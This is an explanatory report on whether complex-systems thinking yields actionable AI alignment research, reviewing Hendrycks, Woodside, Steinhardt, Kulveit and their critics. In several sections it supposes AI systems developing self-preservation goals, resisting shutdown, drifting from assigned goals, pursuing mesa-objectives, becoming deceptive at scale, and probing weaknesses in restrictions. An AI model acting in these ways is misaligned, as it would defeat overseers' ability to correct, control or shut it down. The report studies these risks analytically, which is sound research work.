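# Does complex-systems thinking yield usable AI alignment research, or only general lessons?

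## What the complex-systems framing claims and what would count as actionable

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which deals with any kind of harm from these systems. Since 2022, several researchers in the field have argued for a complex-systems framing, in which AI safety should treat neural networks, the organisations that run them and the societies around them as complex systems, like ant colonies, economies and the weather, and should borrow lessons or methods from the study of those other systems. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by a programmer.) Critics reply that the borrowing has produced maxims, meaning general lessons without quantities or conditions, and little that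 a researcher could test or use.

The dispute is over whether describing large networks as complex systems helps alignment research. Hardly anyone involved denies that the networks are complex in some sense. The question is hard to settle without fixed definitions of the terms and a standard for what counts as help.

### The vocabulary

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes a 1962 definition by Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. A complex system has many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that working out how the whole will behave is "not a trivial matter", even for someone who knows every part and the rules by which they interact. In the case of weather, we can predict that a day next January in the northern hemisphere will be colder than a day in June, but not whether it will rain that day.

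In a complex adaptive system, the parts also adjust to one another and to their surroundings. For example, a city might build a highway to relieve congestion, but the new road attracts new drivers and the jams come back worse than before. In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its own later input. In a price bubble, a rising price draws in buyers who expect it to keep rising, and their purchases push it up further.

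Reductionism means explaining a whole by analysing its parts and how they combine. It works well for a toaster, an example from *Introduction to Complex Systems*, a set of study questions on the website of a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Pushing the lever down starts a fixed series of events that toasts the bread. *Introduction to Complex Systems* also classes a bottle of water as reducible. Nobody could track its molecules, but averages over them give its temperature and pressure.

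Emergence is the appearance in a whole system of behaviour that its parts do not show, such as the patterns of a flock of starlings in flight. Writers on language models have stretched the word to cover behaviour that smaller versions of a system do not show, and much of their literature uses it for sudden jumps in performance. On one test of three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights, roughly) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to this usage. They write that emergence in complexity science requires a new, shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour while leaving out most of the detail, and that the change need not be sudden. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because such a description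 exists for steel and stone. Krakauer and colleagues add that a trained network is a harder case than a fluid, because training adjusts every component individually, so structure in the network cannot simply be counted as order that arose spontaneously.

Safety researchers who use "emergence" to mean a sudden jump will see it as a reason to expect surprises, while those who use it to mean a shorter description will see it as a reason to look for a simpler, higher-level theory, which would make predictions.

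### Three founding statements and a textbook

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out the framing in 2022, in the third post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They wrote about two levels, one of which was the network. A network's functions are spread over many units, its connections are numerous, weak and nonlinear, training organises its contents without a plan, and some models adapt to new tasks from a few examples. From this, Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that reductionism is not enough, because studying the parts separately and adding up the results assumes that separation does not distort the system.

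More than half of the post is about the other level, the research field itself. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that laboratories, funders and researchers also form a complex system, and that its safety depends on many factors, including budgets, competition and safety culture. Because these factors multiply one another, neglecting any one of them can undo progress on the rest. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advised the field to spread its effort over many lines of research. As an example of what they saw as a past mistake, they said that AI safety researchers had put a very large share of their resources into reinforcement learning (training by reward) while few of them worked on other kinds of deep learning.

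In the same year, Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. They started from the boundary between two systems with different goals, which they call an alignment interface. Such interfaces exist between a developer and its AI system, and also between companies, governments and the public. In their view, most alignment proposals focus on one interface and treat the problems at the others as separate or nearly so. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful system with its creators and trust it to sort out politics afterwards. Kulveit and Gavenčiak think it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. For example, an AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people would pose a narrow technical problem at one interface and a political problem at another. The group's research agenda follows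 from this view, in particular its search for a mathematics of how a composite agent, such as a company, relates to the agents inside it.

The third statement is *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023) by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher in whose lab Hendrycks had been a doctoral student. Steinhardt treats the neural network itself as a complex adaptive system, with its weights and layers as the interacting parts. He argues against treating AI safety as ordinary engineering, which relies on reliability, modularity and redundancy. Feedback loops can make a system resist a change or respond disproportionately to it, and emergence means that a failure need not trace back to one faulty component. Even redundancy, which is useful in an aircraft, makes it harder to intervene in a complex system. When one street closes, for example, traffic moves to the next. Similarly, networks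 often learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse. Steinhardt also proposes several safety measures by analogy with other complex systems.

Steinhardt saw a weak point in the analogy, because the parts of a market or an ecosystem are themselves adaptive agents and the neurons of a network are not. His first answer was that groups of neurons might come to act as agents within the network, much as a compulsion in a human brain can seem to defend itself against treatment. His second was that the network sits among users, firms and other AI systems that adapt to it. The second answer is plainly right, but the first was a conjecture when he made it. Evidence that people and chatbots form feedback loops supports the second answer, which is about deployment, but doesn't show whether a network on its own behaves like an ecosystem.

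These statements are not independent. Steinhardt credits Hendrycks as an early proponent of the perspective and thanks Woodside for comments. Two of the three founding texts therefore come from the same circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

The fullest version of the complex-systems framing is the chapter on complex systems by Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. It defines complex systems as systems of many interconnected components whose emergent features cannot in practice be derived by studying the components in isolation. It lists seven hallmarks: emergence, feedback and nonlinearity, self-organisation, self-organised criticality (a tendency to settle near tipping points), distributed functionality, scalable structure and adaptive behaviour. Hendrycks finds all seven in deep learning, AI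 companies and the politics of regulation, and concludes that AI safety is a "wicked problem". The companion questions, *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, explain the term with three contrasting examples. A school timetable is a puzzle with all the information given, a failing refrigerator is a problem that can be solved by investigating it, and plastic pollution is a wicked problem, which people can reduce but will probably never finish solving.

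Hendrycks concedes in the chapter that complexity can lie in our understanding of a system rather than in the system itself. Physicists once regarded superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, as complex. Then they found that electrons in such materials form pairs, and a reductionist explanation worked with pairs as the basic unit. A neural network might likewise stop being complex once somebody finds the right unit of analysis. Hendrycks also grants that the complex-systems view cannot fully make up for the limits of reductionism. He says it supplies a vocabulary and some general lessons, which is much the same as what a critic would say in objecting to it.

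### The seven maxims

The best-known lessons come from the 2022 post. Hendrycks and Woodside took most of them from *The Systems Bible*, John Gall's 1975 book of aphorisms about how systems fail, and added to each an implication for AI or for AI safety research strategy.

| Maxim | Implication that Hendrycks and Woodside drew |
|---|---|
| Systems develop goals of their own as soon as they exist. | AI systems may acquire instrumental goals (goals useful for reaching others), such as self-preservation or power. |
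| Goals inside the system come first. | Subgoals can displace the official goal. A related idea in AI safety is mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that pursues an objective of its own. |
| The structure of a complex system does not ordinarily reveal how it will fail. | Inspecting weights or reasoning at a whiteboard will not uncover every failure; some will come as surprises. |
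| People discover the crucial variables by accident. | Many AI breakthroughs came from tinkering, so research that treats advanced AI as a mathematical object looks unrealistic. |
| A large system made by enlarging a small one does not behave like the small one. | New capabilities will appear with scale, perhaps including deception, and an aligned small system may not stay aligned when it grows. |
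| A system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. | AI may move too fast for human checks, so oversight may have to come partly from other AI systems. |
| A complex system that works has evolved from a simple system that worked. | Developers should make today's simpler systems safe and scale them up with care. |

The 2024 textbook condenses these into five lessons, merging the two maxims about goals into one on subgoals and the two about structure and accident into one on the limits of armchair analysis.

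Hendrycks and Woodside themselves called the maxims highly simplified, but they also made the stronger claim that the study of complex systems is a predictive model for AI safety and not just an explanatory one. Their main example was mesa-optimisation, which they said systems theory had predicted in general form for decades. However, they matched the old aphorism to mesa-optimisation after AI researchers had already described it. The match shows that the aphorism is broad enough to include the case, but not that a reader of Gall in 1975, or in 2015, could have said what to look for in a neural network.

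### Two standards of comparison

Physics-style research studies the same networks without the complex-systems framing, and it gives some idea of what one can fairly ask of that framing. It seeks a few quantitative laws or a mathematical theory covering many networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the emerging theory "learning mechanics". They want it to make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and to be explicit about where it breaks down. One result they cite concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. If engineers scale a network's settings with its width in a particular way, the best learning rate for a narrow network stays close to the best for a much wider one, so they can tune the narrow network and use the same value for the wide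 one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues see complexity, not opacity, as the central obstacle to a theory, but they still expect to find regularities. Their approach overlaps with complex-systems science. One contributor to *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI* describes good complex-systems work as basically the physics way of thinking applied to complex systems.

Biology-style research examines particular trained networks closely, finds structures in them and tests what those structures do by intervening on them. Its main branch is mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that neural networks are grown rather than built, so researchers have to observe, conjecture and try to refute, as they would with any natural phenomenon. They typically study circuits, which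 are sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. If a researcher disables the supposed circuit and the behaviour doesn't change, that is evidence against the explanation. Simon and colleagues judge that the field is still largely qualitative and relies more on human judgement than on compact laws. So a lack of equations cannot by itself disqualify the complex-systems framing.

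### Four tests, and one maxim put through them

This report counts a claim or a piece of research as actionable if it yields at least one of four things. The first is a prediction that could fail, meaning that someone can name in advance an observation that would show it wrong. The second is a method that another team could follow without asking the original team what it meant. The third is a measurement, meaning a rule for reading a quantity off a system such that two people who apply it get about the same number. The fourth is a changed decision, where an identifiable person or organisation chooses differently from how they otherwise would have.

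This is a low bar, since one success is enough. It is lowest for decisions, because a false maxim can change how a research budget is spent as easily as a true one. A changed decision therefore deserves little credit unless there is a separate reason to think the new choice was better.

As Gall worded it, the maxim that systems develop goals of their own is compatible with almost any behavior. It fits an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps with some independence) that wanders from its task, because the wandering can be taken as evidence of the agent's own goal, and it fits one that stays on task, because its own goal may have matched the assigned one so far. Steinhardt more specifically names self-preservation and growth as two goals that emerge across many systems. He wrote in 2023 that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet commonplace in deep networks but that he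 expected them to arise. If they never arose, that would eventually count against his prediction, but the prediction doesn't include a date, a kind of network or a rate.

Turning it into a prediction that could fail would require adding all three. One such prediction is that agents given a task with a fixed end, and no reward for continuing past it, will take some step to avoid being switched off in at least one run in ten, and that larger models in a family will do so more often than smaller ones. The figures are arbitrary, but an experiment could show them to be wrong. Confirming the prediction would still not favour the framing, because a model might behave the same way just from training on many stories about machines resisting shutdown. A prediction specific to complex-systems thinking should depend on interaction. For example, it could say that agents working in a group acquire goals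 such as avoiding shutdown at a higher rate than the same agents working alone, with the model, task and instructions held constant.

A **method** would have to tell an investigator how to find out what goal a system has. One of Steinhardt's examples suggests a way, although he does not develop it. He notes that for some of the COVID-19 pandemic, the reproduction number (the average number of people whom each infected person infects) kept returning to about 1, as if holding it there were a goal of society as a whole. People grew less careful when cases fell and more careful when cases rose, and many policies had surprisingly little effect. No individual held that goal, but an investigator could detect it by disturbing the system in several ways and checking whether it returned to the same state each time. With an AI agent, the equivalent would be to block the route the agent is taking, see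 whether it finds another, and record what result the routes have in common. This would pass the test if it were written out with a list of disturbances and a rule for when to stop. *An introduction to complex systems science and its applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2020) lists formal tools from the wider field, including multiscale analysis and complexity profiles, but the seven maxims use none of them.

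For a **measurement**, the natural quantity is goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. An investigator could record the share of an agent's actions or budget that serves the assigned goal each hour, and compare the last hours with the first. Setting a baseline is hard because an agent also departs from its goal when it is getting confused or when its instructions were ambiguous from the start. A score that combines these cases with the pursuit of some other goal would measure unreliability, which people could already recognize without Gall's work. The investigator would also need evidence that the drift has a consistent direction, for instance that separate runs drift towards the same alternative goal.

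Finally, a **changed decision** requires someone with a choice to make. Suppose a company must decide whether to let an agent run unattended for a week or restart it every few hours with its original instructions. The maxim supports restarting, but it doesn't help the company decide how often to restart or whether the benefit justifies the lost work. A measurement of the agent's drift would help with both. The maxims can also conflict. Hendrycks and Woodside inferred from the unreliability of humans that AI systems may need to oversee other AI systems, but an overseer is also a system, so by the first maxim it will develop goals of its own. A company choosing between a slow human check and a fast automated one can find support for either in the same list. To decide, it would need to know how often each kind of overseer fails.

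## The case that it offers only general lessons

One list of maxims can support two opposite choices, and critics of the complex-systems framing blame the field that supplied the maxims. Their argument, pieced together from several people, has five parts. Complexity science has no shared way of settling disagreements, so its results do not build on one another. Its definitions exclude nothing, so calling a neural network a complex system tells us very little about the network. Its best-known claim, that complex systems are hard to control, is partly true by definition. In arguing against reductionism, its advocates confuse it with the use of linear models. They also seldom show a model that outperforms a rival. If all of this is right, AI safety has little to borrow from the field except slogans.

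The parts of this argument come from a published dialogue, an essay and three comments on internet forums. Some of the critics like complexity science and want it to do better.

### Whether results accumulate

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised the problem of method in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023), a written dialogue with Nora Ammann. Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from fields such as biology and economics into AI safety. Habryka began with a strong prior that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap". He had more than once put a lot of time into such work, including papers from the Santa Fe Institute, the best-known centre for complexity science, and had come away thinking that the writers weren't really saying anything.

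His explanation was that groups make intellectual progress when they share a language and a method that let each member take a small step from where the last one stopped. Experiments and statistics settle empirical questions, and proofs settle logical ones. In his view, much interdisciplinary work starts without any such shared method. If two complexity scientists disagree about whether cities and brains follow the same principle, it is unclear how either could convince the other.

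Habryka also thought that people overvalue expertise compared with general ability, citing as evidence that it is "not that rare" for a researcher to win Nobel prizes in two fields. A commenter objected that it is extremely rare, and indeed only Marie Curie has won the prize in two sciences. This error weakens his argument against importing specialists but does not affect his point about method.

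Ammann was not willing to defend complex systems research as a field at all costs. She agreed that people do hollow work under the label, including one of the papers that had put Habryka off, which she thought applied a clever method to a random phenomenon. But she held that the better work shares methods from physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems. In her view, complexity science is defined by these methods, which can be applied to many subjects, whereas most sciences are defined by a subject, such as living things or markets. Habryka liked this answer, since he also thinks that method unites a field more than subject does, and concluded that perhaps he just lacked a clear account of what the methods were.

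Some researchers in the field also doubt how well its work accumulates. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute and a co-author of *Large Language Models and Emergence*, names entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation as the four pillars of complexity science. His book on the subject introduces the institute's four-volume collection of the field's foundational papers. The network scientist Petter Holme is less sure that these papers are foundational. He writes that many of them did not start a line of research leading to today's complexity science, and that some founded rather different fields. He calls the history of the subject "messy and disconnected".

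Ammann's reply is enough to show that complexity scientists have methods. It does less for the seven maxims, which do not use them.

### Definitions that leave nothing out

Baker (2024), in *On Complexity Science*, describes trying to find out what the field is about and failing to get a straight answer. The standard textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems*, compares the subject to a half-excavated mosaic whose scene the experts can already recognise. The nearest thing Baker found to a description of the scene was a pair of equations, which in simplified notation read:

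dσᵢ/dt ~ F(Mᵢⱼ, σⱼ)

dMᵢⱼ/dt ~ G(Mᵢⱼ, σⱼ)

Here σᵢ is the state of element i, and Mᵢⱼ is the interaction between elements i and j. In the first equation, the states change depending on the interactions and the other states. In the second, the interactions change too, which according to the textbook makes the system a "co-evolving complex system".

Baker objects that the equations describe any dynamical system, meaning any system whose present condition governs how it changes next. He is right. If we combine all the states and interactions into one list, x, the pair of equations becomes dx/dt ~ H(x), which is the general form of a dynamical system. Even a pendulum also fits the equations for a co-evolving complex system if we call its angle a "state" and its speed an "interaction", because each affects how the other changes.

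The textbook's defenders could answer that a speed is not an interaction, and that in ordinary physics the interactions very rarely change. On that reading the definition does exclude some systems, but it gives awkward results for AI. A network co-evolves during training, because its weights change in response to the activity of its units, and it stops when the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. But in a transformer, the design behind most language models, the influence of one word on the processing of another is recalculated for every text. A modeller who counts that influence as the interaction would conclude that the released model still co-evolves. So whether a released model is complex depends on how the modeller labels its parts.

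The lack of an agreed definition extends beyond one textbook. *What complexity science is, and why* (Holme, 2021) collects statements by leading figures that no such definition exists. Herbert Simon, whose 1962 description of complex systems people still quote, said that same year that he would not attempt a formal definition. James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner wrote in 2020 that there is no agreement on what complexity is or on "whether it can be measured". One commenter under *On Complexity Science* was not troubled by this because they had read in *Complexity: A Guided Tour*, by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, that other sciences had been in the same position and turned out well. That is a reasonable view of a young science, but it is less help to an AI researcher who wants to know now what follows from calling something a complex system.

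Baker himself found an answer in an older podcast interview with Krakauer, who defines the field much more narrowly. For Krakauer it is the study of "teleonomic matter", matter that behaves as if it had purposes, and all complex systems carry an encoding of their world inside them. Genomes, brains and computers do this, but a hurricane doesn't, so Krakauer does not count it as a complex system, however intricate its patterns. Baker thought this explained why the textbook put economics, evolution, neuroscience and AI side by side, since each bears on how particles would interact if they could think.

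A commenter answered that thinking is not what makes systems hard to predict. It is hard to predict whether two fluids will form eddies when they meet, although fluids don't think. An employee does think, but it is easy to predict that he will quit if his employer stops paying him. Baker replied that difficulty alone gives no reason to expect economics and chemistry to share problems and solutions. He said agency and self-reference might give such a reason, as might mathematics that nobody can yet solve, such as much of chaos theory, though work on that kind of mathematics did not excite him. Kulveit, who sees complexity science as physics applied to new subjects, does not think self-reference is its core idea.

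Krakauer's definition answers the objection that nothing is excluded, but it also seems to exclude the climate, one of Steinhardt's examples of complex adaptive systems, for the same reason it excludes the hurricane. A lesson drawn from the climate would then no longer come from the same kind of system as a neural network. The network probably does meet the definition, but AI researchers did not need complexity science to learn that a trained network encodes something about the world.

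### Control after the first attempt

A commenter on Steinhardt's 2023 essay calls its main thesis, that complex systems are hard to control, weakly circular. People partly define complexity as difficulty in understanding how a system works, and they will have trouble controlling what they cannot understand. Sarma makes a related point in *Operationalizing complexity*, drawing on control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback. Calling a system complex often means only that it is not simple, and any one of many properties can keep a system from being simple, including instability, evolution and poor communication between its parts. These properties call for different remedies, so "hard to control" may describe several unrelated problems.

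Steinhardt can escape most of the circularity because his definition of a complex adaptive system refers only to what the parts do. His account of emergence does involve difficulty, since it describes behaviour at one scale that cannot be *easily* reduced to behaviour at smaller scales. But controlling a system doesn't always require understanding it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without any model of the air currents. That a system which is hard to understand will also be hard to control is therefore an empirical claim, and it needs evidence.

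The comment is a stronger objection to Steinhardt's evidence, which is a set of examples. A city builds a highway and gets more traffic, or a park introduces a predator and loses native species. These examples usually end after one attempt. But a system with feedback loops also produces information that whoever is trying to control it can use on the second attempt. One of Steinhardt's own lessons illustrates this. Low doses of antibiotics leave some bacteria alive to evolve resistance, so he recommends giving enough to kill them all by a wide margin. Doctors learned this better way of controlling bacteria from the ones that had adapted.

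Steinhardt says that modularity is almost impossible to achieve in complex systems, and cites the branches of the US government, which have found ways around the separation of powers over time. The commenter also pointed out that he doesn't ask how much worse the government would have behaved without that separation. Other parts of the comment are weaker. GPT-4 drafted several of the essay's examples, and the commenter took this as evidence that such models are relatively easy to control, but getting a model to write a list is hardly a test of control.

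The best answer to the point about repeated attempts is that a sufficiently powerful AI system may not allow a second attempt. A commenter under Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 post, however, raised this as an objection to systems theory. Hendrycks and Woodside say that people usually identify failures through experience and testing. If the first serious failure is fatal, experience of it comes too late, which undermines their advice as much as it undermines the trial and error that Steinhardt's critic recommends. Both depend on smaller failures happening first and resembling the large one.

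Control may also matter less than it seems. The Roots of Progress' *How to tame a complex system* accepts that nature is complex and unruly, but calls this "true but irrelevant". We still cannot control the weather much, but we are far less vulnerable to it than our ancestors were, because we irrigate crops and live in better buildings. The AI equivalent would be to restrict what a model can reach, whatever its goals turn out to be. The comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a storm, might look for weaknesses in those restrictions.

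### Reductionism in nonlinear systems

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that the central lesson of complex systems theory is that reductionism is not enough. One commenter replied that he often hears this claim and that it is wrong, because it assumes a reductionist must break a nonlinear system into pieces and then join them with linear equations, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up. Reductionists can instead use statistics, differential equations and repeated calculation, all of which handle nonlinear systems. The commenter gave epidemic models as an example.

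The simplest of these shows what he had in mind. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch a disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and recover at a rate γ:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The model is reductionist because its parts are a rate of transmission and a rate of recovery, which researchers can estimate separately. It is nonlinear because it multiplies S and I together. It also yields facts about the whole epidemic that depend on both rates together. Infections grow only while βS/(γN) is above 1. If β is twice γ, infections peak when half the population is still susceptible, and about a fifth of the population is never infected.

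A small addition to the model accounts for one of Steinhardt's examples of an emergent goal, society's apparent goal during the pandemic of keeping the reproduction number close to 1. Suppose people grow more careful as cases rise, so that transmission falls from β₀ to β₀/(1 + kI), where k measures how strongly they react. While most people are still susceptible, infections settle at the level where each case produces one more, which is I = (β₀/γ − 1)/k. If a policy then cuts β₀/γ from 3 to 2, the number of people infected at any time halves, from 2/k to 1/k, even though people relax as cases fall and the reproduction number returns to 1. The reductionist model can be used to calculate this benefit, whereas the maxim that systems pursue goals of their own would suggest that the policy was futile.

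Complexity scientists often work this way themselves. *what complexity science and simulation have to offer*, an introduction by someone with several years' experience building simulations, recommends computer simulation as one of the field's main tools. To simulate a system, one has to specify its parts and how they interact.

Two anti-reductionist objections are still reasonable. First, an epidemic model works because it can treat millions of people as roughly interchangeable, and nobody knows how far that is possible for the individually trained weights of a network. Second, researchers often hold a system's environment fixed to see which internal differences matter, and then conclude that everything that matters is internal. Ammann gave this more careful version of the complaint in her dialogue with Habryka. The mistake is specific enough to check for in a given experiment. The objection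 is also compatible with reductionism, provided the model includes the environment as one of its parts, as it included people's caution above.

### Models that beat a rival

The most constructive criticism came in response to *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk at a conference in Rotterdam that argued for a wider range of methods in the study of threats to humanity's survival. The speaker presented it as a conversation starter. A commenter named Martijn endorsed the message but warned that advocates of systems thinking have to deliver on its promise right away. Otherwise they risk saying something unfalsifiable, or something that gets applause because nobody would defend the opposite, such as that complex phenomena need complexity.

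He then said what would count as delivering. The advocate should take a model from complexity science and show that it explains something otherwise unexplained, or that it outperforms another model on some feature that matters. He listed six kinds:

- agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following rules
- network models
- models from statistical physics, such as the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours
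- the analysis of dynamical systems
- bifurcation analysis, which finds the points where a small change in some setting makes a system's stable states appear or vanish
- cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to the cells around them

Using these, he added, also makes the idea of complexity more mundane, which he seems to have regarded as a benefit.

Another reader replied that the request for a testable model was itself part of the disagreement. In this reader's view, some people attend to what they can measure and predict, and others to shifting patterns that depend on context. Asking the second group for such a model means asking them to explain the unpredictable in predictable terms, and the reader admitted to having had no success with that. This may describe the two groups accurately, but it concedes the argument, at least for anyone who wants a method that other people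 can use.

Complexity science can sometimes meet Martijn's standard. Baker makes fun of the field with an invented spokesperson, whose colleagues simulate toy scenarios and conclude "therefore X is hard to predict". But the spokesperson also mentions the economic complexity index, which Ricardo Hausmann and César Hidalgo derived from network theory. The index gives higher scores to countries that export many kinds of goods that few others export. Baker says it has predicted economic growth better than any other measure, which is the sort of comparison Martijn wanted.

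Other results have been slow to come. A commenter under the Habryka–Ammann dialogue thinks agent-based models of the economy are promising but says they are tricky to get right because they have so many adjustable settings, and worries about making excuses for an approach that always needs a little more time. A commenter under Baker's essay blames the tools of the 1990s, when people had to write simple rules for their simulated agents by hand, and says they can now use deep learning. That may be so, but Scientific American's *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?* recalls that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s also expected better tools to help, with ever more powerful computers bringing ever more precise models. It adds that, however powerful the computer, people may change their behaviour when they hear the models' findings about them.

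Another reader of the dialogue proposed applying several methods to a single problem in the same computing environment, after agreeing on what makes one answer better than another. This would be the most decisive comparison for AI safety. A reply welcomed the idea, particularly for questions of AI risk.

### Untestable, too vague, or already known

People who dismiss complex-systems thinking as platitudes may be making any of three objections, and answering one does not answer the others.

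One objection is that claims about complex systems are untestable, and relabeling can make them so. *Collapsing the complicated/complex distinction*, a philosophical paper that rejects the distinction, describes the usual view that a complicated system only looks complex and that, with enough work, people can model, predict and manipulate it precisely. If someone claims that complex systems resist control, but then reclassifies every system that engineers manage to control as "merely complicated", no engineering success could prove the claim wrong. Researchers can avoid this by specifying which systems are complex before anyone tries to control them.

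Other claims are testable but too vague to use. One is the maxim that a large system does not behave like the small one it grew from. If every behaviour that researchers measured in a small language model carried over unchanged to a much larger one, the maxim would be wrong about that pair. But a developer who believes it still doesn't know which behaviours to check or at what size to expect a change. An estimate of that size, or at least a shorter list of behaviours, would help.

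The charge that a claim is true but already known applies to the maxim about human reliability and to Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to spread research over many approaches, which they describe as a known fact in finance. But a machine learning researcher may never have met ideas that are routine among investors or accident investigators, and passing them on is useful teaching. The charge holds when an idea is presented as a new insight, or when the person receiving the advice would have followed it anyway.

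Critics cannot consistently say that no evidence bears on a statement and that everyone knows it is true, but they may be right if each objection applies to a different reading of it. In the weak reading, "complex systems are hard to control" means that interventions often have side effects, which every city planner knows. In the strong reading, it means that control stays poor even after many attempts by people who learn from each one. The strong reading could be tested and would matter a great deal for AI, but Steinhardt's examples support only the weak one.

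## The case that it guides research

Defenders of the complex-systems framing make different claims, and refuting one need not refute the others. Hendrycks and Woodside say that systems theory predicts problems in AI. Kulveit and Ammann base their case on the mathematical methods of complexity science and give little weight to its aphorisms. A more modest defence is that general lessons help researchers decide what to work on, even if they cannot predict the result of any experiment.

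### Prediction or relabelling

Hendrycks and Woodside's main example of a prediction was mesa-optimisation, which AI researchers had named in 2019, three years before the two matched it to one of Gall's aphorisms. That order does not settle the matter, because a theory can gain support from facts already known, as long as nobody built the theory to fit them. For example, astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right amount. Gall did not tailor his 1975 aphorisms to neural networks, so to that extent Hendrycks and Woodside have a fair point.

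But Einstein had one theory and one number to match, while Hendrycks and Woodside chose from a whole book of Gall's aphorisms. As an invented example, if such a book had 40 aphorisms, each loose enough to have a one-in-five chance of fitting some important idea in any new field, a reader would find eight matches on average, even if the book contained no insight into that field. Nobody can tell how impressive the seven maxims are without knowing how many others fit AI badly.

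The match between the aphorism and mesa-optimisation is also loose. In a company, a subgoal usually displaces the official goal after somebody has assigned it. A sales department, for example, gets a target because sales help the company, then pursues it even when that harms the company. In mesa-optimisation, nobody assigns the subgoal. Training adjusts the network's weights until it scores well, and a network with the wrong objective can score as well as one with the right objective if both lead to the same actions during training. A company can rewrite its sales target, but a developer needs training examples in which the two objectives lead to different actions, and the aphorism would not have led anyone to that remedy.

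AI safety researchers also have their own argument that systems may come to protect themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and gathers resources. His argument applies only to agents that plan ahead and understand what could stop them. A researcher can use this condition to work out that a planning agent might resist being switched off and that a spam filter will not, whereas Gall's version of the idea applies to both.

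In the comments under *On Complexity Science*, one reader called the power laws that relate a language model's performance to its size "sort of unsurprising", given how common such laws are. Another replied that they are also unsurprising from the viewpoint of computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information about their past. Both were commenting after other people had measured the laws. Expecting a power law is a real prediction, if a weak one, since the error might have fallen in some other way or stopped falling. But a developer deciding how large a model to train needs the exponent. If error falls as size to the power −0.1, halving the error takes a model about 1,000 times larger, while an exponent of −0.3 requires one only about 10 times larger.

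Hendrycks and Woodside's claim is closer to relabelling than to prediction, judging by the evidence they offered. Researchers might still derive new predictions from the same lessons.

### A toolkit that belongs to physics

Kulveit would defend the framing by pointing to its mathematics rather than to Gall's aphorisms. In his comments on *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI*, he describes complexity as a direction in which physics can expand. Physicists have traditionally expanded their field by studying smaller, larger and more energetic things, but understanding the building blocks of matter doesn't let them predict what happens when many blocks interact in nontrivial ways. Those who worked on that problem found mathematics that applies in many places. Kulveit's examples include the mathematics of networks, statistical mechanics (which derives the behaviour of a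 large collection from the probabilities of its possible states), phase transitions, and renormalisation (which works out which small-scale details still matter at larger scales).

A standard result about networks shows how such a method differs from a maxim. Suppose many AI agents exchange messages, and one of them picks up a harmful instruction that it may pass on. The maxim would be that failures spread through connected systems. Network theory gives a threshold. Let T be the probability that the instruction passes along any one link, and k the number of links that an agent has. In a large network whose links are random, the instruction can spread widely only if

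T × (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩ > 1

where the angle brackets mean an average over all agents. The fraction is the average number of onward links from an agent that the instruction has just reached. If every agent has four links, it equals 3, so T must be above one in three. If nine agents in ten have two links and the rest have 22, the average number of links is still four, but the fraction rises to 12, and any T above one in twelve is enough. Messages reach the well-connected agents more often, and those agents then have more places to send them.

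The formula is actionable in every sense that this report uses, because a developer could measure T, check the threshold in a simulation and decide to protect the best-connected agents first. The formula assumes random links and independent transmissions. A real deployment may violate both assumptions, but the developer can check whether it does.

Kulveit openly concedes that nobody can show what complex-systems science adds beyond physics applied to unusual subjects. Stefan Thurner and Peter Klimek, who co-wrote the standard textbook, trained as physicists, and so did Albert-László Barabási, who became famous for studying real networks such as the internet. Kulveit thinks the separate name exists partly because universities classify research by subject, so a physicist who studies markets instead of electrons may struggle to stay in a physics department.

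The border between complexity science and economics is no clearer. A commenter under *On Complexity Science* recommended *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* but did not know whether it counted as complexity science. The paper finds that dense lending between banks makes a financial system more stable when shocks are small, but more fragile once shocks pass a certain size. This result is a phase transition with a stated condition, and it is useful whichever field it belongs to.

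A participant in the discussion of Ammann's dialogue agreed with her that method, not subject, defines complexity science, and cited a study of which mathematical formulas appear in which subjects. Formulas clustered by subject, but not drastically more than a random sample would. The participant concluded that ordinary sciences are not united by method, so a field united by method would be new. But the finding could equally count against a separate field, because if economists and biologists already take their mathematics from everywhere, they do not need one to bring it to them.

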